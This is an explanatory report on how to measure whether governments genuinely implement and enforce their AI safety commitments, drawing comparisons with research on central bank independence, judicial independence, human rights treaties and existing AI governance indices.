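# Measuring whether governments mean what they say about AI safety

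## What is the difference between formal and substantive commitment to AI safety?

Nearly every government says it is committed to governing AI responsibly, but far fewer can show what they have done about it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found some form of commitment in 128 of the 135 governments it assessed, but evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy framework was in force. The index covers more than safety, including gender equality, labour rights and the environment, and its data stop in September 2025, but anyone comparing governments on AI safety runs into the same gap between commitment and implementation.

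AI safety policy is the part of AI governance that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, such as misuse of a model for cyberattacks or weapons, failures in critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over highly autonomous software. Most of it is recent. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, dates the surge of political attention to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the G7 countries drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers, Britain and the United States set up public AI safety institutes, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Binding laws followed, with the EU adopting its AI Act in 2024 and South Korea's AI Basic Act taking effect in January 2026. Safety rules for the most advanced systems apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable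 general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify these companies by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, and sometimes by revenue as well.

Formal commitment is whatever a government has declared or enacted on AI safety, including its laws, its strategies, the declarations it has signed and the bodies it has created. Substantive commitment is what the government does to make those commitments binding in practice, including when this means giving up something it values. A statute with heavy fines is as formal as a summit communiqué, though it gives the government more to act on later. The definition of substantive commitment includes sacrifice because acts that require little of it don't distinguish sincere governments from insincere ones. A ministry could run a workshop on AI risk whether or not it was sincere, but one that orders a prized national company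 to hold back a product has given something up.

### Five places where a commitment can stop

Suppose a country's parliament passes a law requiring frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to a regulator. This is adoption, the first step. If nothing follows, the country has only the text of a law, but anyone who counts laws will still credit the country with it.

The law then needs detailed rules that specify what makes an incident "serious", how many days the developer has to report it, what the report must contain and whether a near miss counts. Until those rules exist, no one could prove that a developer that stays silent has broken the law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argued that whether anything in a proposed US framework for frontier AI was enforceable depended on defining its terms precisely.

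Substantive commitment also requires capacity, which means staff, budget and legal powers. The centrepiece of the same US proposal is a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that grew out of the US AI Safety Institute. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore constrain developers in proportion to CAISI's capacity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A government could enact such a rule in full and later make it ineffective by cutting the evaluator's budget, without changing the rule's text.

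Many countries seem to stall at this point. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026. It found that 16 had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only 7 had such arrangements on an item that covers governance architecture, resources, willingness to govern and implementation capacity. The low figure is only suggestive, because the item combines willingness with ability, the two things we would most like to distinguish.

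Once a regulator has rules and staff, it still has to apply the law to particular developers. It does so through formal steps, which are official acts with legal effect on a developer, such as a binding information request, a subpoena, an opened proceeding, an order, a lawsuit or a fine. General guidance to industry and ministers' speeches don't count, because they don't require a named company to respond.

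In the last stage, consequences, a formal step ends in an enforcement outcome, which may be a correction, a settlement, an order, a penalty, a court ruling or a closed file. In the invented case, the regulator demands a missing incident report. Two histories that look the same up to that demand can then end differently. The developer may file the report and change its procedures, or it may refuse and the regulator may let the matter lapse.

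Governments do not always take the stages in this order. Britain developed capacity before it had a statute. It kept delaying AI legislation, as Kraus notes, but its AI Security Institute went on evaluating frontier models. In December 2025 the institute published a report that, according to the World Internet Conference, brought together research on more than 30 systems. A regulator may also take action against a developer under older consumer or data protection law where no AI rule exists.

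### Why a state may adopt rules it does not apply

Sociologists call the separation of an organisation's declared structure from its practice "decoupling". *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) used the idea to explain why formal structures kept growing in schools, hospitals, businesses and public agencies. The prevailing theory held that organisations create offices, rules and programmes because these coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding that members broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspection too vague to coordinate much.

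Their answer was legitimacy. An organisation adopts the departments and procedures that society regards as proper, because funders, courts and the public then support it and do not accuse it of negligence. Their smallest example is the No Smoking sign, which helps protect an organisation from that accusation even if nobody enforces it.

When the adopted rules clash with the work, Meyer and Rowan see four possible responses, each with a drawback. The organisation can refuse the expected rules and lose support. It can follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, who soon grow disillusioned. It can admit that the rules do not fit the work, which ruins their value, or promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is not legitimate. Decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the rules on display but lets practice vary, avoids these problems. The organisation also keeps inspection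 to a minimum, because inspection would expose the gap. Accrediting bodies and government agencies cooperate by taking credentials at face value, in what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith".

The 1977 article makes a theoretical argument, with illustrations, about organisations rather than states. Meyer later extended it to states in *World Society and the Nation-State* (Meyer, Boli and colleagues, 1997), which argued that many features of modern states derive from models that circulate worldwide, and that decoupling is one of the properties states acquire this way. On that view, we should expect many countries to adopt similar AI strategies and institutes, and we can infer little from the similarity about what each country will do.

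Besides reputation, industrial policy can give a government a reason to adopt a rule but not enforce it, once the rule threatens a domestic company. Kraus describes how France proposed in 2022 to extend the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then about eighteen months later joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation of the same models. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and Cédric O, one of its co-founders and a former secretary of state for digital affairs, had warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The evidence linking Mistral to France's change of position is timing and personal ties, so the link is plausible but not proven. The episode also concerns how a rule was made, not how it was applied, but the interest that turned France against the rule would still exist when a regulator had to apply it.

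Foreign pressure can affect both whether a country adopts a law and whether it enforces it. A country may copy a law to count among serious states, and then hesitate to use it against a powerful ally's companies. According to Kraus, by August 2025 the Trump administration had lobbied against implementation of the AI Act, and the president had signed an order describing tariffs and other countermeasures against foreign policies that harm US companies, such as digital service taxes.

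The state may also lack people who can do the work. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, warns against reading low implementation scores in developing countries simply as lack of ambition, and points to financing, technical evaluation capacity and bargaining power. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in US states, concludes that capacity limits, the politics of growth and industry influence can operate together, which makes it hard to attribute a given failure to any one of them.

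The best evidence on whether gaps between policy and practice are deliberate comes from companies. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap could be intentional or could emerge without anyone planning it. This probably also applies to governments with several ministries and agencies, which resemble such firms. An unapplied rule is therefore good evidence of a gap, but it does not reliably show bad faith. For this reason, substantive commitment is a matter of conduct, and a government that means well but never acts does not have it.

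A hollow promise can still have an effect. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, argued that governments often ratify human rights treaties as window dressing, and that their practices sometimes get worse afterwards. They also argued that the growing legitimacy of human rights gives civil society independent influence, which improves what states actually do. If AI safety follows the same course, others may be able to hold a government to a declaration it never intended to honour.

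### Compliance indicators and reliance indicators

A compliance indicator measures how far a state carries out and applies its own AI safety rules. For example, it records whether the regulator issued the required guidance by the legal deadline, and whether a formal step followed when a developer failed to report an incident covered by the rule's wording.

A reliance indicator measures whose evidence a state's safety decisions rest on: the developer's word, or checks by the state or an independent party.

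Both are working definitions, and no established index appears to use this pair of terms. The World Internet Conference, for example, scores "governance readiness", which covers a country's preparedness but not its record of action against developers.

Reliance should be measured separately because a state can follow its rules fully and still know very little. If a law requires only that developers publish a safety document, a regulator that collects every document has a perfect compliance record, even though every judgment about danger in those documents is the developer's. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this circularity in the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. The companies define what safety means, evaluate whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results, and they don't have to justify their decisions before any forum. A government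 that bases its own decisions on such reports has adopted the logic of confidence and good faith that Meyer and Rowan found among accreditors.

The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. A compliance indicator has almost nothing to measure in a state without a binding rule, but that state may still do well on reliance if its own experts test the models and ministers act on the results.

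### Government commitment, company compliance and safety

Someone who says a country "takes AI safety seriously" may mean what its government does, how its companies behave, or how safe the resulting systems are, and these are only loosely connected.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades company behaviour. Its reviewers found a persistent gap between the governance frameworks that companies publish and their actual safety practices, which is another case of decoupling, this time within firms. Government rules also affect the grades. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reported that binding Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting, along with voluntary national standards, give Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators. A company's grade therefore reflects both its own choices and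 its legal obligations, so it cannot show how committed a government is. A developer may follow a rule that no regulator has ever enforced, out of caution or for the sake of its customers, or break one despite a very strict regulator.

A government can carry out its AI safety policy without making AI safer. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on decoupling, distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy prescribes but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. The review argues that the means–ends gap has become the more prevalent and consequential of the two. It also argues that where the link between means and ends is unclear, internal structures grow more complex, reform never finishes, and resources drift away from core goals.

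An AI regulator could, in good faith, demand every required test, check the results and penalise each late filing, while the tests miss the capability that matters. Its commitment would still have passed through all five stages. For the gravest risks, the link between rules and safety is very unclear because the conditions that could trigger catastrophic outcomes are, according to the World Internet Conference, insufficiently understood. A high commitment score is therefore evidence that a government acts on its rules, but judging whether they are the right rules requires other evidence, mostly technical.

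### Which government?

A government is rarely a single actor. In the United States, the federal executive and the states have moved in opposite directions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* records that Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had established federal AI safety requirements. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without a federal law to replace them, while California alone enacted 18 new ones, by Kraus's count. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the states as laboratories in which the most pro-regulatory bills fail and modest ones that mirror industry practice become law. The federal government's stated goal is a framework that would override the patchwork of state laws. A single score for the United States would average state legislatures that add rules with a federal executive that wants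 fewer.

In North Carolina, the executive built formal structure in place of a statute. *Between Niti and Nyaya* reports one interviewee's view that the state needed an executive order, an AI leadership council and accelerators inside its departments because legislation was probably not coming. A single agency can also have conflicting tasks. When the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI, it told the body to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, as Kraus reports. An official there might therefore test a model rigorously and also oppose another country's testing rule.

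The EU's AI Act applies in every member state, so a country can receive credit for a binding rule that its own parliament did not write. A score for adoption should therefore name the legislature that passed the rule, and a score for application should name the regulator with the power to apply it. For a member of the EU or of a federation, these may be in different capitals.

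## How have other fields measured the gap between law and practice?

Economists and legal scholars have compared law with practice for decades, mostly by scoring each country on its legal texts, scoring it again on what its officials did, and checking how closely the two scores agree. The most useful studies also test which score more closely tracks an outcome, such as inflation or economic growth.

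### Central banks

A government that controls its central bank can have it print money to cover a deficit, which raises prices. Many governments therefore give the bank legal independence and a mandate to keep prices stable. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, treat this independence as a way for a government to choose how strongly to commit to stable prices. They studied up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989.

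For the formal measure, they read each bank's charter and coded 16 features from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term scored 1 if it was longer than eight years and 0 if it was shorter than four. Other features included who appoints and dismisses the governor, who prevails when the bank and the government disagree, and whether price stability is the bank's main goal. Limits on lending to the government carried half the total weight. The researchers ignored how each law worked in practice to keep the legal score separate from the practical one.

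Their main measure of central bank independence in practice was turnover, the number of times a year that a country changed its central bank governor. A government that often replaces the governor has many chances to install someone compliant, and a governor who expects to leave soon has little reason to pursue long-term policies. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or just the finance minister, changed. The average governor lasted about a year. Argentina's bank nevertheless ranked above the median for legal independence.

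Industrial and developing countries had almost identical median legal scores, 0.33 and 0.34, but they differed greatly in practice. No industrial country averaged more than one change of governor every five years, while more than half of the developing countries did. Across the whole sample, legal scores had almost no correlation with turnover.

In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation, and turnover explained little. In developing countries, legal independence had no detectable relationship with inflation, but turnover had a strong one.

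Cukierman and colleagues converted each inflation rate π into D = π/(1 + π), the share of its value that money loses in a year, so that a few hyperinflations wouldn't dominate the results. In developing countries, each additional change of central bank governor per year was associated with a D about 0.28 higher. By that estimate, a country that changes governors every two years would have a D about 0.08 higher than one that changes them every five. If the second country's inflation were 10%, the first's would be about 21%.

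High inflation also causes some of the turnover among central bank governors, because it discredits them and they can lose their jobs. The researchers found that turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and that inflation in one decade predicted turnover in the next. Legal independence raises a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes critics who suggest that countries wanting economic stability may be the ones that create independent banks.

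The legal index's success in industrial countries also came from one group of provisions, the limits on lending to the government. When the researchers separated the components, the rules on the governor, policy-making and objectives added nothing significant. A broad index of AI laws will probably show a similar pattern, with one or two clauses accounting for most of the result and the rest adding noise.

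Cukierman and colleagues also measured how closely each government kept to its own law by dividing the governor's actual average term by the legal term. On its own, this ratio gave results similar to those for turnover, but when they entered both in the same regression, only turnover remained significant. A governor who leaves after two years is in a weak position whether the legal term was two years or six. Similarly, a state can comply perfectly with AI rules that require little, so a compliance score needs to be read alongside a record of what the state did.

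### Courts

Feld and Voigt applied the same approach to judges in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003). A government's promise to respect property is more believable if an independent court can enforce it, and investors who believe the promise should invest more. In a sample of 57 countries, judicial independence as written in law had no effect on growth in income per person, but independence in practice had a positive effect.

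In *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*, Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014) repeated the exercise with newer data. Their formal measure has 12 variables, such as who appoints the judges of the highest court, whether a judge's term is renewable and whether the court must publish its decisions. The practical measure has eight, which cover what happened to the highest court between 1970 and 2010. A country earns more points the longer its judges actually serve, up to 20 years. It scores 0 on a second item if actual terms departed from the legal ones, and 0 on a third if even one judge was removed early. The remaining items record whether the government changed the number of judges, let their pay or the court's budget fall in real terms, altered the court's legal basis or failed to carry out its rulings.

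The researchers collected these facts by sending questionnaires to judges, lawyers, academics and activists in each country. They asked for events and legal details, not opinions about how independent the courts were. Several people replied for most countries, so the researchers could check the answers against each other.

Across 114 countries, the correlation between legal and actual judicial independence was -0.01. Hayo and Voigt (2003), in *Explaining de facto judicial independence*, had reported a correlation of 0.22, also low, for about 80 countries using the earlier data. Researchers could therefore learn very little from a constitution about how the government treated judges.

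Actual judicial independence was again associated with economic growth. Voigt and colleagues estimated that moving from a completely dependent judiciary to a completely independent one would raise a country's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points. No country is likely to change that much. A more realistic improvement of one standard deviation corresponds to 0.3 points. Both estimates are valid only if independence causes the growth, which a comparison across countries can't establish by itself.

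Hayo and Voigt attribute the gap to when governments have to make sacrifices. A government that writes judicial independence into its constitution pleases the population, foreign investors and aid donors, and gives up little at the time. Obeying a court can later force it to abandon a policy it wants. This is close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described in organisations, except that here the temptation to disobey returns with each unwelcome ruling.

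Feld and Voigt (2004), in *Making Judges Independent*, extended the original data to 73 countries and tested the components of the practical index separately. The components most closely linked to economic growth were normal terms of office, few changes in the number of judges and competitive judicial pay. These are routine administrative facts, but a government that wants to control a court will probably have to change one of them.

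### Regulatory agencies

Regulators are the closest precedent for the bodies that now oversee AI developers. Legislators often make regulators independent, as they do central banks, because appointed officials have less need than elected politicians to please voters in the short term. Scholars have also adapted the pair of measures to regulators, and Voigt and colleagues summarise two of the results.

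An earlier study by Voigt found little divergence between the legal and actual independence of competition agencies, which police mergers and cartels. Both kinds of independence were associated with higher productivity. Voigt and colleagues call the small divergence noteworthy because, in most cases where researchers have measured both for a public agency, the correlation has been low. The result means that nobody should assume a gap between law and practice before measuring it. Van Aaken and colleagues found that countries with more independent prosecutors had less corruption.

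Even an accurate measure of an agency's independence from ministers would cover only part of what matters for AI, because an agency can be free of political interference and still take no action against companies.

### Human rights treaties

Researchers usually measure a country's formal commitment to human rights by whether it has ratified a treaty. They measure practice by scoring how its government treats people, based on recorded abuses. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared ratification with practice for 166 countries over nearly forty years, in five areas of human rights law.

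Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not, but violations still appeared to be common among ratifying countries. After Hathaway controlled for other influences on a country's record, ratification was "not infrequently" associated with worse ratings than expected, though full democracies seemed to be an exception. In an essay for general readers, Hathaway gave the example of the Convention against Torture, whose members' torture practices were, on average, almost indistinguishable from those of non-members.

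Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested their argument about window dressing and civil society against records of government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found support for it.

Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, was more optimistic, arguing that ratification improves practice on average. Governments sometimes ratify hoping that nobody will press them to comply, but Simmons found that this was not typical. Simmons uses statistics and case studies to examine civil and political rights, women's rights and torture in detention, among other subjects. The book attributes the improvement mainly to people inside the country who have a stake in the right and can invoke the treaty in court or build a movement around it, and less to pressure from the United Nations or other states.

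These findings conflict less than they appear to. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) note in *Justice Lost!* growing evidence that human rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies and in states with strong civil society. It may fail in the most abusive states, where people most need it. A treaty could therefore improve human rights on average and still change nothing in those states. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and some may join because they already comply.

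The measure of practice is weaker here than for central banks, because a government can hide torture but not the departure of its central bank governor. A country that admits journalists and monitors may also look worse than one that keeps them out. One response is to use latent-variable models, which estimate a hidden trait from several imperfect records.

### Formal commitments that gain force later

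Later work on courts suggests that formal commitments are worth recording, even though the correlation between law and practice can be as low as -0.01. In *Mapping Constitutionally Safeguarded Judicial Independence* (2010), the economists Hayo and Voigt call legal independence the single most important predictor of actual independence. In *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence* (2018), they followed up to 87 countries for as many as 61 years and found a positive relationship between the two.

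Comparing countries at one moment can give a different result from following the same countries over decades. Countries with similar constitutions may have very different politics, which can hide any effect of the text in a comparison between them, even if a stronger text helps within each country over time. The long-run result needs some caution, because Hayo and Voigt report that their findings changed considerably when they added countries and years to the first version of their study.

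Hayo and Voigt explain how a government could come to obey a rule it ignored a decade earlier, starting from what deters it from breaking the rule. The main deterrent is opposition, such as criticism in parliament, hostile press coverage or mass protest. But everyone benefits from successful opposition whether or not they took part, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Groups already organised for some other purpose can overcome this problem more easily, and a free press can tell them when the government breaks a rule. Putting the rule in writing probably helps too, because it gives people who disagree about much else a common standard for what counts as a breach.

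The same could happen with AI safety laws. Suppose a country enacts a duty to report serious incidents and its regulator ignores several missing reports in the first two years. Journalists could still ask about the duty, and a later government could enforce it without a new vote. If the law allows private claims, an injured person could also use it in court.

There is evidence against counting on unused laws to become useful later. When Voigt and colleagues compared changes between their two rounds of data, countries that had improved the actual independence of their courts grew faster, while improvements in legal independence had no significant effect. Cukierman and colleagues checked whether central bank laws began to matter in developing countries once governor turnover was low, and found no sign that they did. Legislators can also repeal an unused rule before anyone finds a use for it.

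It therefore makes sense to record an unused AI law as a formal commitment, with its date, and to check later whether it is being used. Such a law is more likely to come into use in a country with working courts, a free press and organisations that care about the subject.

### Why some practical measures worked

The best measures of practice record public events with clear dates. Two researchers who disagree about a country's politics can still agree on the day its central bank governor left. These events also involve something the government cares about. Keeping a governor who refuses to finance the deficit means finding the money elsewhere or spending less, and carrying out an adverse court ruling can mean giving up a policy. A government that only wanted to look committed would have to make such sacrifices repeatedly to score well, which would make it hard to call its commitment fake.

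Expert judgement can still add information. Cukierman and colleagues also sent monetary policy specialists a questionnaire on matters such as how tight the limits on lending were in practice, and obtained usable answers for 23 countries. In a regression on 22 of these countries, the answers helped to explain inflation even after the researchers accounted for turnover. They considered the questionnaire noisier than the legal index because respondents applied their own standards, but it captured things that no public event revealed.

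Even the good measures detect interference better than they detect commitment. Iceland changed its central bank governor only once in 29 years, the lowest turnover of any industrial country, yet it had the highest inflation in that group. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that some long-serving governors stayed because they did what the government wanted. Voigt and colleagues concede that a dictator who filled the highest court with family and friends could score very well on their index of judicial independence, since he would never need to remove a judge or cut the court's budget.

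The same would be true of an AI testing body. We would learn a lot about the government if a minister dismissed the body's director a week after an unwelcome finding about a domestic company, but little if the director served ten years without incident, because a respected expert and an obedient one might both last that long. The informative cases are those where the two would act differently, such as when a test result threatens a release that is central to the government's industrial policy.

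### What does not carry over to AI

The central bank results came from 214 observations, each covering one country in one decade. AI safety law is too new to provide comparable data, with South Korea's act in force only since January 2026. Voigt and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate judges' actual terms under a new constitution until judges have served under it for some time. They used four decades of events partly for this reason, and partly because a government needs time to earn a reputation for respecting its courts. An AI institute director appointed in 2023 may still be in a first term, so average tenure provides almost no information yet.

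There are also very few companies to regulate. Suppose three incidents in a year fall under a country's reporting rule. A regulator that acts on a third of such incidents would take no action in about 30% of those years, while one that acts on a tenth would take none in about 73%. A year without action is therefore some evidence that the regulator rarely acts, but it could easily happen under the more active regulator too. If all three incidents involve one developer, the evidence is weaker still, because the regulator may have made a single decision about that company and applied it three times.

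Rules on AI change faster than central bank charters, which changed so seldom that Cukierman and colleagues could assign one legal code to each decade. The US executive order that revoked earlier federal AI safety requirements shows how quickly the standard for judging a government can disappear. The index for courts treats any change to a court's legal framework as a bad sign, because stability protects judges. That would be a poor assumption for AI, because a government may amend a rule either to weaken it or to keep up with the technology, and someone has to read each amendment to tell which.

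Finally, AI safety has no outcome measure equivalent to the inflation rate. Cukierman and colleagues could discover that turnover was the better measure in developing countries because they could compare it with inflation in every country and decade. The worst outcomes that AI safety rules are meant to prevent may occur once or never, and a year without a disaster could reflect either careful enforcement or luck. For now, researchers can follow individual cases closely, comparing what a government did with the rule in force at the time and with what it stood to lose by acting.

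## What do existing AI governance indices measure?

Most measures of AI governance score a country's laws, strategies and guidelines, and sometimes evidence of programmes the government has run. None of these measures scores whether regulators apply the rules to companies, though some come closer than others.

### Counts of laws and readiness scores

The simplest approach is to count laws. Stanford University's annual AI Index tracks how many AI-related bills countries have passed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this count covers only G20 members, which leaves out nine of the paper's twenty jurisdictions. A count also ignores content, so a statute that sets up an advisory committee can add as much to the total as one that lets a regulator stop a product launch. Nor does it measure what happens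 after a law is passed. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator hosts 89 state profiles, but inventories like this often list instruments and their status without showing which duties they impose, or on whom.

The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers 195 governments. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of whether each government can use AI for public benefit, covering government capacity, the technology sector and data infrastructure. A country with a flourishing AI industry can therefore score well, but that industry may also give the government a reason not to apply its rules, as may have happened when France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models. The index also mainly measures the capacity to use AI, and a ministry that is good at buying software may have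 nobody who can test a frontier model.

The AGILE Index measures governance more directly. It rates 40 countries on 43 indicators, drawing on policy documents, governance practices, research output and exposure to risk. But it measures national governance capacity, so it doesn't show whether or how a regulator applied a particular rule.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI scores countries from 0 to 100. A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and partner organisations searched for public evidence from 135 countries, covering November 2023 to September 2025. They assessed 376 policy frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines) and 828 government initiatives (programmes, projects, institutions or activities that a national government designed, funded or mandated).

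*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the volume on the index's method, describes how researchers score this evidence on 17 policy topics, such as children's rights, impact assessments, and safety and security. A country can earn up to 22 points on each topic, 16 for its frameworks and 6 for its initiatives.

Most of the framework points depend on the type of document. A draft earns 1 point, a guideline 7, and the highest-scoring type 12. Where the scale separates binding from non-binding documents of the same type, the binding one earns only one more point. The remaining four points depend on whether the framework applies across sectors, whether the government consulted stakeholders, how fully the text covers the topic, and whether it provides for implementation, for example by naming a responsible body or requiring monitoring. A framework that exempts defence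 and security loses a tenth of its points. On most topics, a country's only framework loses half its points if it applies just to the state or just to private actors.

Researchers count a draft only if it was still active during the study period, for instance because parliament was discussing it. They don't score drafts on consultation or implementation, so a draft can earn at most 3 points. When a country has two frameworks on a topic, the published formula averages their scores, so a weak guideline could lower the score of a country that also has a strong law.

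Each initiative earns 2 points, for up to three initiatives per framework, so a workshop earns as many points as an independent oversight body.

If a country adopts a law on AI safety that earns all 16 framework points and then does nothing with it, the country scores 16 out of 22 on the topic, or about 73 on the 100-point scale. If a ministry then runs three training courses on the law, the score rises to 100, even though no company has yet been required to do anything.

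A country's overall rank depends very little on AI safety. Based on the published weights, policy on safety and security makes up about 3% of the total score before penalties, the same weight given to the share of the country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. Norway ranks first, Britain 7th, the United States 27th, South Korea 37th and China 42nd, but these ranks are not a good measure of commitment to AI safety.

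### What the index found about implementation

The average country scored about 35. Developed economies averaged 55 and developing ones 27. Adams and colleagues found an implementation rate of 55% for active frameworks overall and 45% for those in developing countries.

These figures are based on a low bar for implementation. The researchers recorded a gap only when they found a framework but no corresponding government action, so a single initiative was enough to avoid one. The 55% is therefore the share of cases in which they could find and verify any such action. The true share would be higher if some governments acted without publishing evidence of it.

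Of the 104 countries with some active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops to implement one, but only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies, 23 had standards or certification mechanisms, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Governments had mostly chosen the activities that require the least of them and of companies. An oversight body is a better sign of commitment because it gives the state some capacity to apply a rule, but the index doesn't track whether the body used its powers against a developer.

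The topics show a similar pattern. AI literacy is among the strongest, with some activity in 106 countries, while only 18% of countries require the government to disclose its algorithmic systems. In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that funders and advocates are partly to blame because they favour work that is easy to measure and uncontroversial. He warns that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade.

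The index's treatment of the EU makes progress on binding rules look more widespread than it is. Between the two editions, researchers recorded 76 cases in which a country's framework on a topic became enforceable. The AI Act accounts for 51 of them, because the index credits it to each of the 21 member states covered, on up to ten topics. Some of the Act's duties did not yet apply when data collection ended, and the EU later revised the schedule for several obligations on high-risk systems. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the Act's influence may hide how little enforceable rules have advanced elsewhere. But they assessed initiatives country by country, so a member state couldn't earn implementation points simply because the Act existed.

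One part of the index scores conduct directly. Researchers looked for credible reports that governments had deployed AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy, such as social scoring or discriminatory public services. They found cases in 35 countries, which lost between 4% and 10% of their scores. But this penalty covers only governments' own use of AI, so a state could avoid it without ever applying a rule to a frontier developer.

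Adeleke and colleagues say the index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their objectives. Of the stages a commitment passes through, the index covers adoption well and capacity partly, but does not reach application.

### Scoring what a law provides for

Prabhakar and colleagues published their framework in August 2026 for the narrower purpose of scoring policy texts in a way that another evaluator can check. They score a national "portfolio" of all the official instruments a country had adopted by a fixed date, so an evaluator cannot pick only the most flattering document or combine rules that were never in force together.

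The framework has 25 criteria, each divided into more specific questions that evaluators answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a defined search found no relevant provision, and 2 means the government acknowledged the issue without a specific commitment. A score of 3 means there is a concrete but incomplete provision, 4 means there is a clear one that covers the main points, and 5 means there is a detailed one that names the responsible actor and the procedure. Evaluators must cite the provision behind each score.

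If evaluators can't establish whether a provision exists, they mark the question "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1. Otherwise, a government whose rules are hard to find, or available only in a language the evaluators can't read reliably, would appear to have no rules.

One criterion, enforceability, covers a rule's legal status, the means of detecting violations, and the available corrective action, sanctions and routes for review. A law could score very well on all of these without its regulator ever having opened a case. Similarly, a country earns a 5 on the independent audits criterion if its policy mandates audits for all high-risk applications and strongly encourages them for others, whether or not anyone has carried out an audit.

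Prabhakar and colleagues place enforceability under "effectiveness and feasibility", but they specify that effectiveness here means design and readiness, before any outcome has been observed. Their examples show why it is still useful to separate the parts of enforceability. Someone who checked only whether Japan had an AI law would miss that its AI Promotion Act sets no fines or criminal penalties for private companies, although it allows the government to request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose noncompliance.

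Prabhakar and colleagues compare seven countries and the EU in prose and leave full scoring under their framework to later work. They give scores only to illustrate the question about legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each receive a 5, and Singapore's voluntary governance framework a 2. They add that these scores do not account for the enforcement record.

They also propose that future research compare design scores with enforcement actions and compliance records. The two could easily turn out to be weakly related, given that Voigt and colleagues found a correlation of about zero between legal and actual judicial independence. Until someone makes that comparison, a high design score shows that a government has given itself the means to act, but not how likely it is to use them.

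### Mapping who owes what

Schwab and colleagues worked at the finer level of individual provisions. They studied "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still influence how AI models are used and regulated. Their sample of twenty includes Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and leaves out the United States and China. Between June and July 2026 they searched official sources for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification of models, prohibitions and the detection of breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. For each provision they recorded who had the duty, what legal force it had and what consequences it stated, but they did not give an overall score.

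The study found 101 relevant instruments across twenty jurisdictions, sixteen of which had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI, so it may be unclear which companies and products they cover. Japan and Kenya had general AI instruments in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals.

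Binding rules rarely applied to the companies that build models. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules in force requiring providers to assess systemic risk. Nearly all the evaluation bodies in the sample had no power to act on their findings. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions required anyone to share the results with a named authority, so in most jurisdictions the organisation that produced the analysis could keep it to itself.

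This detail makes the mapping the most useful starting point for a compliance indicator, because it shows which duties a regulator could apply and to whom. Most of these jurisdictions have no binding duties on developers for a regulator to enforce. An index that gave every inactive regulator the same low mark would not distinguish these cases from those where a regulator had a rule and ignored it.

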